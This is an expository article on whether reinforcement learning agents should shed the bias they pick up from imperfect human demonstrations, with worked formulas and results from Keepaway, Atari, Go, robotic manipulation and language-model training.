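# Whether Bias from Imperfect Human Demonstrations Should Be Removed during Reinforcement Learning

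## How human demonstrations bias a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Because trial and error is slow, engineers often start the agent off with recordings of people doing the task and train it partly to imitate them. The resulting bias toward human behaviour helps most at the beginning. Once the agent has experience of its own, the bias may limit its performance or may keep its behaviour sensible, and researchers disagree about which. Many training methods weaken the bias as learning goes on, but whether they should remove it entirely is an open question.

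### How an agent learns from reward

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes each action a in each state s. The agent learns by searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ of at most 1.

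A reward measures one step only. Sacrificing a chess piece costs something now and may win the game, so the agent needs a prediction of everything that follows an action. That prediction is its *value estimate*, Q(s, a): the total future reward it expects from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. The part of the agent that learns value estimates is the *critic*. In Q-learning, one of the early methods, the critic corrects an estimate after every step:

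Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a small step size. The term in brackets is the difference between the old prediction and a better-informed one. Repeated updates spread information about a reward back to the estimates for earlier states, one step at a time.

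The critic gets this direct evidence only about actions that someone has tried. The agent therefore has to *explore*, meaning take actions that do not currently look best. Under a common rule, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q and occasionally takes a random one.

Random exploration works poorly when rewards are rare. Suppose a task requires twenty choices between two actions and gives a reward only at the end, if every choice was right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and until the first success the critic has no reward to learn from. An agent that copies a person well enough to make each choice correctly 90% of the time succeeds about once in eight attempts.

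*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) gave an early measurement of the gain from demonstrations. Its agent, DQfD, trained on 42 Atari games with a small set of human recordings for each. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored better on 41 of the 42 games than a comparable learner without demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. A good part of the benefit was therefore faster learning. DQfD also beat the best human recording in 14 games, so continuing to use the demonstrations throughout training did not limit it to the human level in those games.

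### Copying, and two things called bias

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and the actions that a person or another agent took in them. Hester and colleagues, for example, mention an earlier Atari method that used a trained agent's play, which was better than the human data on most games. The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which needs no reward and trains a policy by supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrated action as the correct output.

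The best-known weakness of behavioural cloning is covariate shift. Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning*, explain that the cloned policy is trained on states the expert visited but, when run, encounters states its own actions lead to. A small mistake takes it to an unfamiliar state, where it makes another, and the demonstrations don't show it how to recover. An expert can help by labelling the states the learner reached, as in the DAgger method, though this is tiring. Reinforcement learning also helps, because the agent experiences the consequences of its mistakes and can learn to recover.

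"Bias" can mean two things here. *Demonstration bias* is the learner's tendency toward demonstrated behaviour. *Demonstrator error* is a systematic or random way in which the demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. Suppose a robot arm's operator always swung it wide around a shelf that is no longer there. The arm's tendency to swing wide is demonstration bias, and the wasted distance is demonstrator error. If the operator had taken the shortest path, the arm's tendency to copy it would be just as strong but would waste no distance. Showing that people make mistakes is therefore not enough to justify removing demonstration bias, since much depends on how large the mistakes are and whether the agent can detect them.

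A policy cloned from demonstrations can also make mistakes that the demonstrator did not. If an expert's actions change little from one moment to the next, the cloned policy may learn to repeat the previous action and ignore the scene, which Zare and colleagues describe as a "copycat" failure. Many methods pull the agent toward a *base policy*, usually one learned from demonstrations, so they also pull it toward that policy's faults.

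### Where the pull enters

Demonstrations bias an agent most simply through its *initial weights*, as in AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program. According to Hester and colleagues, its developers trained a network to predict 30 million expert actions, then used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning through self-play. When demonstrations are used only in this way, the later objective has no term that refers to the experts. But the bias remains in the weights and, through them, affects the experience the agent gathers, because a player that begins with human openings learns mostly about positions that follow from them. To remove this bias, one can train until reward has overwritten it, though this may never happen, or restart from random weights and lose the head start.

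DQfD adds an *imitation term in the loss*, the quantity that training drives down. For each demonstrated state the term is

max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

where a_E is the demonstrator's action and the margin m(a) is zero for that action and positive for every other. The term reaches zero only when the demonstrated action's value stands above all others by at least the margin. Hester and colleagues had a technical reason for it. Recordings cover few of the possible actions, so the untried ones start with arbitrary values, and Q-learning, which always looks to the maximum, would chase and spread the highest of these. The margin cures that. It also writes the demonstrator's preferences into the critic: an untried action gets a low value because nobody demonstrated it, before any reward has shown that it deserves one.

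The *imitation weight* sets how strongly the objective pulls the agent toward the demonstrations, and a *decay schedule* can reduce it to zero during training. But stopping the imitation loss does not erase what the agent has already learned from it. The low Q estimates stay until the agent tries those actions, and an agent that mostly takes the action with the highest Q will seldom try them.

Demonstrations can also be kept in the *replay data*, the stored past steps from which the agent keeps relearning. DQfD never overwrites its demonstrations and samples them with a priority bonus. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes the same arrangement. Removing the bias would mean deleting the recordings and the bonus, though how much bias there is to remove is debatable. Q-learning uses a recorded step to learn what followed an action, whoever took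 it. In its basic tabular form, it converges on the right values from anyone's data, provided that the data keep covering every action in every state. The distortion comes from finite data, which give the critic plenty of information near the states the human visited but little elsewhere.

A *bonus in the reward* works differently because it changes the agent's objective. When the bonus is added to a task reward, removing it means setting it to zero and then giving the critic time to adjust, since its old estimates still include the bonus. The extreme case is SQIL, a method in Zare and colleagues' survey, where the only reward is 1 for every demonstrated step and 0 for everything else, so removing it would leave the agent with no reward.

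At each step, some methods have a set probability of executing an action chosen by the demonstrator, or by a policy cloned from the demonstrator, instead of the agent's own. This steers the agent into useful states without changing the objective. A schedule can lower the probability to zero, after which the agent has to handle whatever states its own actions lead to.

Finally, designers can keep a *frozen base policy* to propose actions and use a learned score to choose among them. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes a simple version for language models, called filtering, in which the original model generates texts until one passes a check. Further training of the score cannot remove this bias, because the score is only used to choose among actions that the base policy proposes, so removing the bias would require a different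 source of proposals.

### The regularised objective

A single formula makes the pull explicit, and much of the debate turns on it. Write π₀ for the base policy. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The *KL divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions the agent takes. It is zero when the two policies agree, grows as the agent favours actions that the base policy rarely takes, and is infinite if the agent takes an action that has probability zero under the base policy. The number β is the imitation weight.

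*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) identifies this objective in two main ways of training language models: reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward reflects human preferences, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a check of correctness. The algorithms used in practice optimise approximations of this objective, so what follows describes their target, which they may not reach.

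For a single decision the best policy has an exact form. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can bring no gain, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) turns that condition into algebra: r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) must come out the same for every action. Solving for π gives

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that no other policy does as well, using little more than the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. He also traces the formula back to control theory of the 2000s, well before its use on language models.

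A made-up case shows the effect. Four actions are open to the agent, and the demonstrators nearly always took A.

| Action | Reward | Base policy | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 2.5% | under 0.1% |
| B | 1 | 9% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 13.8% | under 0.1% |
| C | 2 | 1% | 1.2% | 6.1% | 83.7% | over 99.9% |
| D | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

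When β is very large, the reward has little effect and the agent reproduces the base policy. When β is near zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-reward action that the base policy ever takes. In between, β determines how much extra reward an action needs to overtake one the demonstrators preferred. The demonstrators preferred A to C by 90 to 1, so C overtakes A only when its reward exceeds A's by more than β times the natural logarithm of 90, or about 4.5β. If C's reward is higher by 2, that happens once β falls below about 0.44.

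Action D has the highest reward, but its probability stays at zero in every column because it lies outside the base policy's *support*, the set of actions that policy gives non-negligible probability. Removing the penalty makes D available, and the optimal policy switches to it. Shrinking β toward zero therefore differs from setting it to zero when the demonstrators left out an action entirely. Whether the switch is desirable depends on whether D is a good action the demonstrators missed or one the reward overrates by mistake.

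Korbak and colleagues note that maximising reward alone also makes the policy collapse onto the single best output, or the few that tie for best. They argue that this would harm a language model even if the reward were perfect, because nobody wants a model that can write only one text. The argument is weaker for a robot with one best way to grasp a cup. They prefer to interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the base policy as the prior belief and the reward as evidence. Under that interpretation, removing the base policy means discarding the prior.

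The same form holds over many steps, with a value estimate replacing the one-step reward. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the version for a model that generates text piece by piece, where the value is future reward minus future penalties for departing from the base policy. In practice, an agent has only its critic's approximation of that value, and a small β magnifies the critic's errors. At β = 0.1, overrating an action by 0.5 multiplies its odds by about 150.

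### The question and four answers

Researchers disagree about what should happen to the pull toward demonstrated actions as the agent's own value estimates improve. Some would remove it completely by reducing the imitation weight β to zero, so that the final policy depends only on reward. Others would remove it only in states where the critic rates another action above the demonstrated one. A third group would keep β above zero throughout training, often because they doubt the reward itself. A *misspecified reward* is a proxy that differs in some situations from the outcome the designers want. The remaining approach is to correct the demonstrator's errors before deciding how strong the pull should be. Correction matters little if the demonstrator is *near-optimal*, meaning within a small stated gap of the best possible total reward, but it matters a great deal otherwise.

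## The case for removing the bias completely

The case for reducing the pull toward the demonstrations to zero is that demonstrations and the reward serve different purposes. The reward defines the task, while demonstrations solve the problem of exploration by taking the agent to rewarding situations that random play would almost never reach. Once the agent has found the reward and learned which actions earn it, it no longer needs the demonstrations. Any remaining pull draws it away from higher-reward actions and back toward whatever its teachers did.

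Taylor, Suay and Chernova (2011) made an early version of this argument in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability*. They wrote that people give noisy and suboptimal demonstrations, partly because their ability is limited and partly because their bodies and speed of action differ from the agent's. The quality of the teaching therefore limits an agent that only imitates. To do better, the agent has to learn from its own experience and be free to act on what it learns.

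### What a remaining pull costs

Supporters of complete removal argue that a permanent pull caps the agent at or near human level. How low the cap sits depends on the method and on the size of the pull. Take the earlier task of twenty choices, all of which must be right, and a person who gets each one right 90% of the time. That person succeeds in about 12% of attempts. Now suppose that the agent has learned to choose correctly every time but still hands each choice to the person with probability ψ. Its chance of success is

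(1 − 0.1ψ)^20

which gives 36% when ψ is 0.5, 82% when ψ is 0.1 and 100% when ψ is zero. Even the half-and-half agent does three times as well as the person. Still, deferring on one choice in ten costs it nearly a fifth of its successes, and more training won't win them back.

The regularised objective also allows a bound on the loss. Let a* be the action with the highest reward. A policy that always takes a* has a KL divergence of log(1/π₀(a*)) from the base policy, and the optimal regularised policy must score at least as well on the whole objective as that one does. It follows that

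expected reward ≥ r(a*) − β · log(1/π₀(a*))

If the demonstrators took the best action half the time, the pull towards their behaviour lowers the agent's average reward by at most 0.69β. If they took it once in a hundred times, the loss can reach 4.6β. If they never took it, this bound no longer applies, and the loss can be as large as the gap between the reward people earn and the highest reward possible. In the earlier example with four actions, the base policy earns 0.11 on average. The regularised agent earns 0.32 at β = 1, while action C would earn 2 and action D, which nobody demonstrated, would earn 10.

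"Human level" is a loose description of the limit that this bias places on performance. A weak bias toward imitating people who sometimes do the right thing does little harm. The argument for removing the bias is strongest when the best behaviour is something no human has tried, provided that the reward scores that behaviour correctly.

### Human-Agent Transfer, step by step

Taylor, Suay and Chernova based their method, Human-Agent Transfer (HAT), on this argument. They tested it on Keepaway, a simulated robot football game in which three "keepers" try to keep the ball inside a 20-metre square while two "takers" try to win it. The keeper with the ball can hold it or pass to either the nearer or the farther teammate. An episode ends when the takers get the ball or it leaves the square. The agent's reward is the time the ball stays in play.

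The method begins with *demonstration*. A person watches the game and presses keys to tell the keeper with the ball when to pass and to whom. If the person presses nothing, the keeper holds the ball. The software records each state and the action chosen. The first teacher demonstrated twenty episodes in less than three minutes.

In the next step, *summarising*, a rule-learning program turns the recordings into an ordered list of if–then rules that test some of the 13 distances and angles the agent receives as input. The program needed only four rules for the first teacher, the last being a default for situations the others didn't cover, and these predicted over 87% of the teacher's choices in cross-validation. Summarising also gets around the mismatch between the picture of the pitch that the person sees and the 13 numbers that the agent receives.

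In the last stage, *independent learning*, the agent plays and learns value estimates with Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning that corrects each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one available. Taylor and colleagues compared three ways of letting the rules influence this stage:

- **Value bonus.** The agent adds a constant 10 to its value estimate for whichever action the rules recommend. For the first 100 episodes it has to take that action. The bonus amounts to giving the critic different starting values, which later experience can overrule.
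- **Extra action.** The agent gets a fourth option, "do what the rules recommend", alongside holding and the two passes. After 100 episodes of compulsory use, it learns when this option pays and when it doesn't.
- **Probabilistic policy reuse.** At each decision the agent follows the rules with probability ψ, explores at random with probability ε, and otherwise, with probability 1 − ψ − ε, takes the action with the highest value estimate. ψ shrinks over time.

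Only probabilistic policy reuse removes the demonstrator's influence on a schedule. The method was originally designed to transfer an agent's old policies to new tasks. In that version, according to *Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer* (2013), the agent's reliance on an old policy fades within each episode. In HAT, its reliance on the demonstrator fades over the whole of training.

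Taylor and colleagues set ψ to 0.999, which did at least as well as the other values they tried, but they didn't specify whether 0.999 is the starting probability or the factor by which ψ shrinks. It can't simply be the starting probability in the formula above, because they also set ε to 0.10 and the two add up to more than 1. It is probably both, because *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Confidence-Based Demonstrations* (Wang and Taylor, 2017) describes a successor to HAT that uses the same number as the initial probability and as the factor that multiplies it at every time step. Wang and Taylor also found 0.999 best for Keepaway. Their agent explores at random only when it isn't following the rules, so the probabilities sum to 1.

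If the decay factor is 0.999, ψ halves after about 693 reductions and falls to a tenth after about 2,300. If ψ is reduced at every decision and the agent makes one decision a second, a rate chosen only for illustration, ψ would fall to a tenth in less than 40 minutes of a 30-hour training run. Reducing ψ only once per ten-second episode would stretch this to more than six hours, so the decay factor alone doesn't determine how long the bias lasts.

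### What happened in Keepaway

Taylor and colleagues ran each version ten times for 30 simulator hours. Without demonstrations, the agents needed 13.5 hours to reach an average episode of 14 seconds. With under three minutes of human play as demonstrations, the value bonus cut this to 10.1 hours, the extra action to 8.57 and probabilistic policy reuse to 7.9.

By the end of training, the differences were smaller. Episodes lasted an average of 14.3 seconds without demonstrations, 15.1 with the value bonus, 16.0 with the extra action and 15.2 with probabilistic policy reuse. Only the extra action's improvement over learning without demonstrations was statistically significant. Every group's average, including that of the agents trained without demonstrations, exceeded the human teacher's average of 10.4 seconds.

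In some trials with methods other than probabilistic policy reuse, the agent started well but then improved less than it did in other trials. Taylor and colleagues suspected that it had settled into a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a better one exists. They never saw this with probabilistic policy reuse, and they credited the decay of ψ. This supports removing the bias, but they did not report how many trials got stuck or run a comparison with ψ held constant. The extra action, which leaves the human's advice available permanently, also had the highest average final score of the three methods, so removal may be unnecessary when the agent can choose whether to follow the advice.

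They then tested probabilistic policy reuse with different teachers. Subject A had years of research experience with Keepaway, Subject B was new to it but practised for about 100 games, and Subject C practised for ten. In the table, "early gain" is the difference between the agent's episode length before learning starts and that of an untrained agent. "Total" is the sum of the average episode lengths at each hour of training, so faster learning raises it.

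| Demonstrations | Teacher's average (seconds) | Early gain (seconds) | Final average (seconds) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 14.3 | 380 |
| Subject A | 10.4 | −0.30 | 15.2 | 411 |
| Subject A, 10 episodes only | 7.5 | −2.23 | 15.8 | 407 |
| Subject B | 10.5 | 3.35 | 15.7 | 423 |
| Subject B, two actions only | 5.2 | −1.26 | 16.0 | 404 |
| Subject B, game at about five times the speed | 4.3 | −2.37 | 16.0 | 401 |
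| Subject C | 11.3 | 0.15 | 16.2 | 424 |
| Best episodes of A and C | 17.2 and 18.0 | 2.15 | 15.7 | 431 |
| Worst episodes of A and C | 4.6 | 0.37 | 16.1 | 419 |

The most informative results come from Subject B playing with a handicap. Taylor and colleagues either sped up the game until the teacher could barely react or took away the pass to the farther teammate. Each change cut the teacher's average by half or more. The agents that learned from these demonstrations started worse and learned more slowly, but their final scores did not differ significantly from those of agents taught by Subject B without a handicap. They still collected more total reward than agents that had no demonstrations. In the pooled episodes of A and C, demonstrations about four times as long likewise raised total reward but not the final score.

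This is good evidence that an agent can overcome the influence of a bad teacher, but it comes from three people and one game. The game's reward also matched exactly what the designers wanted, which was to keep the ball longer, so the agent's own experience reliably exposed the teacher's mistakes. If the reward had been wrong in some situations, the same process could have removed good human habits just as efficiently.

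HAT's rules also fail to capture an expert's policy accurately when they are learned from a single demonstration, according to *Action Categorization for Computationally Improved Task Learning and Planning* (2018). Wang and Taylor list other sources of error: the teacher may be inconsistent, the rules may lump together situations that call for different actions, and no teacher can demonstrate every situation. Biasing the agent toward the rules can therefore mislead it even when the teacher is excellent.

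### Two other fixed schedules

Robotics researchers apply the same idea to the training objective. Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced *demonstration augmented policy gradient*, or DAPG, in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017). A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly, making an action more probable when it turned out better than the policy's average in that state. The size of that difference is the action's *advantage*, A(s, a). DAPG first trains the policy by behaviour cloning. It then follows a gradient with two parts, which *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) writes out as

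g = Σ (agent's own steps) ∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a) + Σ (demonstrated steps) ∇ log π(a | s) · w(s, a)

The first sum is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second makes the demonstrated actions more probable, by an amount that depends on the weight w. If w were zero everywhere, only reinforcement learning would remain. In training iteration k the weight has the form

w = c · λ₁^k, with λ₁ between 0 and 1

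where c is a scale that depends on the current advantages. With λ₁ = 0.95, for instance, the second factor halves about every 14 iterations and is below 1% after 100. Rajeswaran and colleagues explain the decay by a change in the agent's needs. Early in training the demonstrated actions are at least as good as the ones the policy would choose, but once the policy performs about as well as the demonstrators, "we do not wish to bias the gradient".

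*Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* reports that DAPG solved tasks on a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom that standard reinforcement learning could not, and that its policies coped better with changes in an object's mass and shape. *RRL* (2021), which used 25 demonstrations per task, justifies the fading term as Taylor and colleagues justified theirs, on the grounds that it lets the agent learn to outperform the expert.

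DAPG's retention of the demonstrators' style complicates the idea of complete removal. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that, in simulation, DAPG's policies outperformed the demonstrations "while still retaining their stylistic aspects". The weight on the demonstrations shrinks toward zero, which phases out their direct influence on training, but the policy started from a human way of moving the hand, and the reward gave it no reason to abandon that way where another would have scored no better. Whether the bias also disappears therefore depends on whether the reward favors different behavior.

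Li and Xiang (2023), in *Vanishing Bias Heuristic-guided Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, put the decaying influence into the reward signal. Their source of human bias is a formula they wrote by hand, not a set of demonstrations, but the schedule would work for either. In the game Lunar Lander, an agent has to set a spacecraft down between two flags. Li and Xiang added a penalty h that grows with the craft's distance from the landing pad and with its tilt. The critic learns toward the target

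r − α · h(s, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

and every ten iterations the program replaces α with p · α, where p lies between 0 and 1. α starts at 100, so with p = 0.9, for example, it would fall to 1 after about 440 iterations. Li and Xiang argue that guidance of this kind usually leads to a local optimum if the agent trusts it for too long.

Li and Xiang compared three versions of deep Q-learning, each with and without the fading penalty, over 100 test landings. With the penalty, the success rate rose from 63% to 99% for the standard version and from 50% to 86% for a version that uses separate networks to choose an action and to value it. It fell from 98% to 90% for a version that takes the lower of two value estimates. This last version already succeeded so often that it had little to gain from guidance, and guidance may have made it worse. Li and Xiang did not test an agent with a constant α,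 so their results show that early guidance often helps, but not whether fading it improved anything.

### From Go to language models

The best-known success for this side of the debate is AlphaGo Zero, which used no human demonstrations. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, began by learning to predict expert moves and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published the following year, started from random weights, knew only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. The match does not isolate the effect of human data, because DeepMind had also changed the network and the search, but it showed that a program can reach superhuman Go without human demonstrations. Go is also close to an ideal case for this approach, because its simulator is fast and exact and its reward, winning, is undisputed.

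David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, have since extended the argument to AI in general. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that high-quality human data is running out and that imitation alone is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important fields. They point out that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs are by definition missing from human data. An agent also outgrows a fixed dataset, whereas its own experience becomes more challenging and informative as it improves.

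Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs that mathematicians had written, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Like HAT, AlphaProof started from human examples, but its own experience soon outweighed them.

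Silver and Sutton also argue from history. An agent that learned to reason by imitating people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that imitated people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by testing hypotheses against the world, which an agent that only copies human thought cannot do. Physics World reports a shorter version of the argument from Silver's talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where he said that giving a machine existing human knowledge does not show how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

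Silver and Sutton propose more than setting an imitation weight to zero. Language models often learn from rewards based on human judgement, in which an expert rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton argue that this also limits the agent, because it cannot discover a strategy that the rater undervalues. They want *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences, such as a student's exam results rather than a teacher's opinion of the lesson. People can still supply such a reward, for example by reporting whether they liked a cake after eating it. On this view, removing the pull toward human actions still leaves the agent limited by what human raters can recognize as good.

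They concede that self-taught game players never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems, and that human data gave language models a breadth those players lacked. They also accept that autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. They suggest adjusting a reward that turns out to be wrong as users express concern, but acknowledge that this guarantees nothing. The essay sets out a research agenda, and the successes it cites come mostly from games, mathematics and code, where a program can check the result.

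DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the closest that language models have come to AlphaGo Zero. Developers usually train a model on worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that stage. It rewarded a base model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the requested format. The model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose steeply, and it began to write longer solutions and check its own steps. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's conclusion that, given the right incentives, a model can develop problem-solving strategies that nobody explicitly taught it.

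R1-Zero is only partly comparable to AlphaGo Zero. R1-Zero's base model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including plenty of mathematics, so its first attempts were human in style. DeepSeek's training objective also included a KL penalty that kept the model close to a reference copy. R1-Zero shows that a model pretrained on human writing can do without human demonstrations of *reasoning*, which is a weaker claim than that a model can learn without starting from human data.

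Other developers then removed the penalty as well. DAPO, an open training recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, has no KL term. Its developers reasoned that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway, so the penalty is unnecessary. DeepSeek reported that the best penalty strength for DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025, varied between domains, and that a weak penalty, or none, could give better results in mathematics. A program can check the final answer in mathematics, so mathematics suits removal for the same reason as Go and Keepaway.

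Even with β at zero, the human demonstrations these models first learned from still influence their weights, as they did in AlphaGo. Lines of reasoning that the base policy almost never produces seldom appear in training, so they are rarely reinforced.

### Unreadable reasoning and the fixed clock

One of the main objections to removal also comes from R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages mid-solution. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek brought examples back, training the base model on a few thousand long, readable solutions before applying reinforcement learning. Models, including R1-Zero, had written many of these solutions and people had edited the results, so they were not human demonstrations in the strict sense. DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

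A supporter of removal can reply that nothing went wrong with R1-Zero's learning. The reward was for correct answers, so the model had no incentive to keep its working legible. If readability matters, designers should reward it, as the language reward partly did. This reply is reasonable, but it requires designers to list everything they want. Imitation had produced readable prose without anyone having to specify it, and the value of that readability became obvious only after training had reduced it. The small loss of accuracy from the language reward also suggests that correctness and readability conflicted slightly. If so, more training on correctness alone would not have restored readability.

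The other main objection is that a fixed decay schedule depends on the number of steps or iterations, not on what the agent has learned. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) criticises DAPG for reducing the influence of demonstrations at the same rate whether they are good or bad. The agent may lose the guidance of an expert it has not yet matched, or continue to be influenced by a novice it has already overtaken.

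The agent's performance also depends on how quickly the human's influence fades. In Wang and Taylor's 2017 experiments, a decay factor of 0.999 worked best for Keepaway and 0.9999 worked best for a version of the video game Mario, so the human's influence lasted ten times as long in Mario. When the Mario factor was 0.9991, which makes the influence fade about nine times as fast, performance dropped soon after the start. They also warn that a reuse probability too close to 1 leaves the agent so little exploration that it struggles to outperform its teacher. Wang and Taylor (2018), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reuse of Prior Knowledge*, describe this setting as crucial in such methods for avoiding a suboptimal final result. An engineer has to find it by trial and error for each task, which uses up some of the practice that the demonstrations were supposed to save.

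Using a single decay schedule for the whole task has another weakness. Suppose that ψ falls to a tenth after 2,300 decisions, and that a dangerous situation comes up once in a thousand decisions. By then the agent has met that situation only two or three times, which is hardly enough to learn a reliable value for each action, but it has lost as much of the teacher's advice there as in common situations. Later versions of HAT address this by estimating confidence for individual states. The agent may also still perform worse than the demonstrator when the schedule ends. In the 2017 Mario experiments, the agents still scored below their human demonstrator's average of 1,876 points when training stopped.

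Supporters of a fixed schedule can answer that withdrawing the advice at the wrong time mostly delays learning. If the reward is right and the agent keeps exploring, it can go on learning without the advice, as the students of the handicapped Keepaway teachers did. This answer works well for a simulator, where failure does no damage and another thirty hours of practice are easy to run. It is much weaker for a robot that can break something, or for any agent whose designers have to stop training before it has caught up. One advantage of a fixed schedule over more adaptive rules is that it doesn't rely on the critic to determine when the human is wrong, so a critic that overestimates the value of what the agent has discovered can't cause an earlier withdrawal.

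## The case for letting the agent's value estimates decide

People are seldom equally good at every part of a task. A robot's operator may line up a grasp perfectly and then carry the object by a needlessly long route. A decay schedule weakens the operator's influence on both parts at the same rate, although the agent might find a better route within an hour and need help with the grasp for days. The agent can instead use its critic's value estimates to compare its own action with the operator's in each state, and stop imitating the operator wherever its own action is rated higher.

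If its value estimates were exact, an agent following this rule would always take the better of the human's action and its own, so it would do at least as well as the human and at least as well as it could by ignoring the human. The dispute is about what happens when the estimates are wrong.

### The Q-filter

Nair and colleagues introduced the best-known version of the rule, the *Q-filter*, in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2018). Their agent has a critic and a separate *actor*, the network that chooses actions. Training pushes the actor toward actions with high value estimates and, through an imitation loss, toward the demonstrated actions. The filter switches the imitation loss on or off for each demonstrated state:

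loss = ‖π(s) − a_E‖² if Q(s, a_E) > Q(s, π(s)), otherwise 0

Here π(s) is the actor's choice and a_E is the demonstrator's. The critic's estimates, not a schedule, determine when imitation applies. It stops in a state once the critic's estimate for π(s) is at least as high as for a_E, and it resumes if the estimates change back.

Suppose that in one state the demonstrated action is worth 6, and the critic estimates this accurately because the recordings contain many examples of the action. The table shows three situations that could arise during training.

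| Situation | Estimate for the agent's action | True value of the agent's action | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is still clumsy | 3 | 3 | On, rightly |
| The agent has found a better action | 8 | 8 | Off, rightly |
| The critic overrates an untried action | 9 | 2 | Off, wrongly |

In the last row, the arm might be about to throw the object across the table, which nobody has tried. If it does, the poor result lowers the estimate below 6 and imitation resumes. In a simulator this wastes a few attempts, but on a real robot the throw can break something. An agent that learns only from recordings never tries the throw, so its estimate is never corrected. The filter can also fail when the critic underrates a good new action, because imitation then stays on and pulls the agent away from the experience that would correct the estimate.

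Overestimates are more common than they would be by chance, because the actor selects the action with the highest estimate and so tends to select one with a large positive error. Suppose there are ten actions, the critic's estimate for the demonstrated one is exact, and its estimates for the other nine have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If all ten are equally good, at least one other action will have a higher estimate than the human's in 511 of 512 cases. If the human's action is better than every other by 1, the filter still switches imitation off 79% of the time. That falls to 19% only when the human's lead reaches 2.

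Researchers call this problem *overestimation*. Two of the three learners that Li and Xiang tested on Lunar Lander use a second estimate to guard against it. A similar remedy for the Q-filter would be to train several critics and weight the imitation loss by the share that rate the demonstrated action above the agent's own. A small, uncertain advantage for the agent's action would then weaken imitation instead of ending it.

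### Letting recorded rewards sort the demonstrations

DQfD, the Atari agent, has no such filter. Its margin loss favours the demonstrated action whatever reward followed. For example, suppose two routes lead to a reward of 1, one in six steps and the other in ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step is worth 0.59 on the short route and 0.39 on the long one, by reward alone. If the demonstrator took the long route, the margin loss pushes the agent to value that route's first step more highly for as long as the loss remains in the objective.

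Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, built a small grid world with this structure and demonstrated only the longer path. They compared DQfD with their own method, *normalised actor-critic*. Both learned the longer path from the demonstrations, which contained nothing better. Once they could practise, normalised actor-critic switched to the shorter path while DQfD stayed on the longer one. Gao and colleagues attribute this to DQfD's imitation loss. The loss does not always have this effect, since DQfD surpassed its human demonstrations in some Atari games.

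Normalised actor-critic has no imitation loss to switch off. It derives its policy directly from the value estimates:

π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α], where V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

The number α sets how random the policy is. This is the exponential formula from the regularised objective with a uniform base policy, so any preference for the demonstrated actions has to come from the value estimates.

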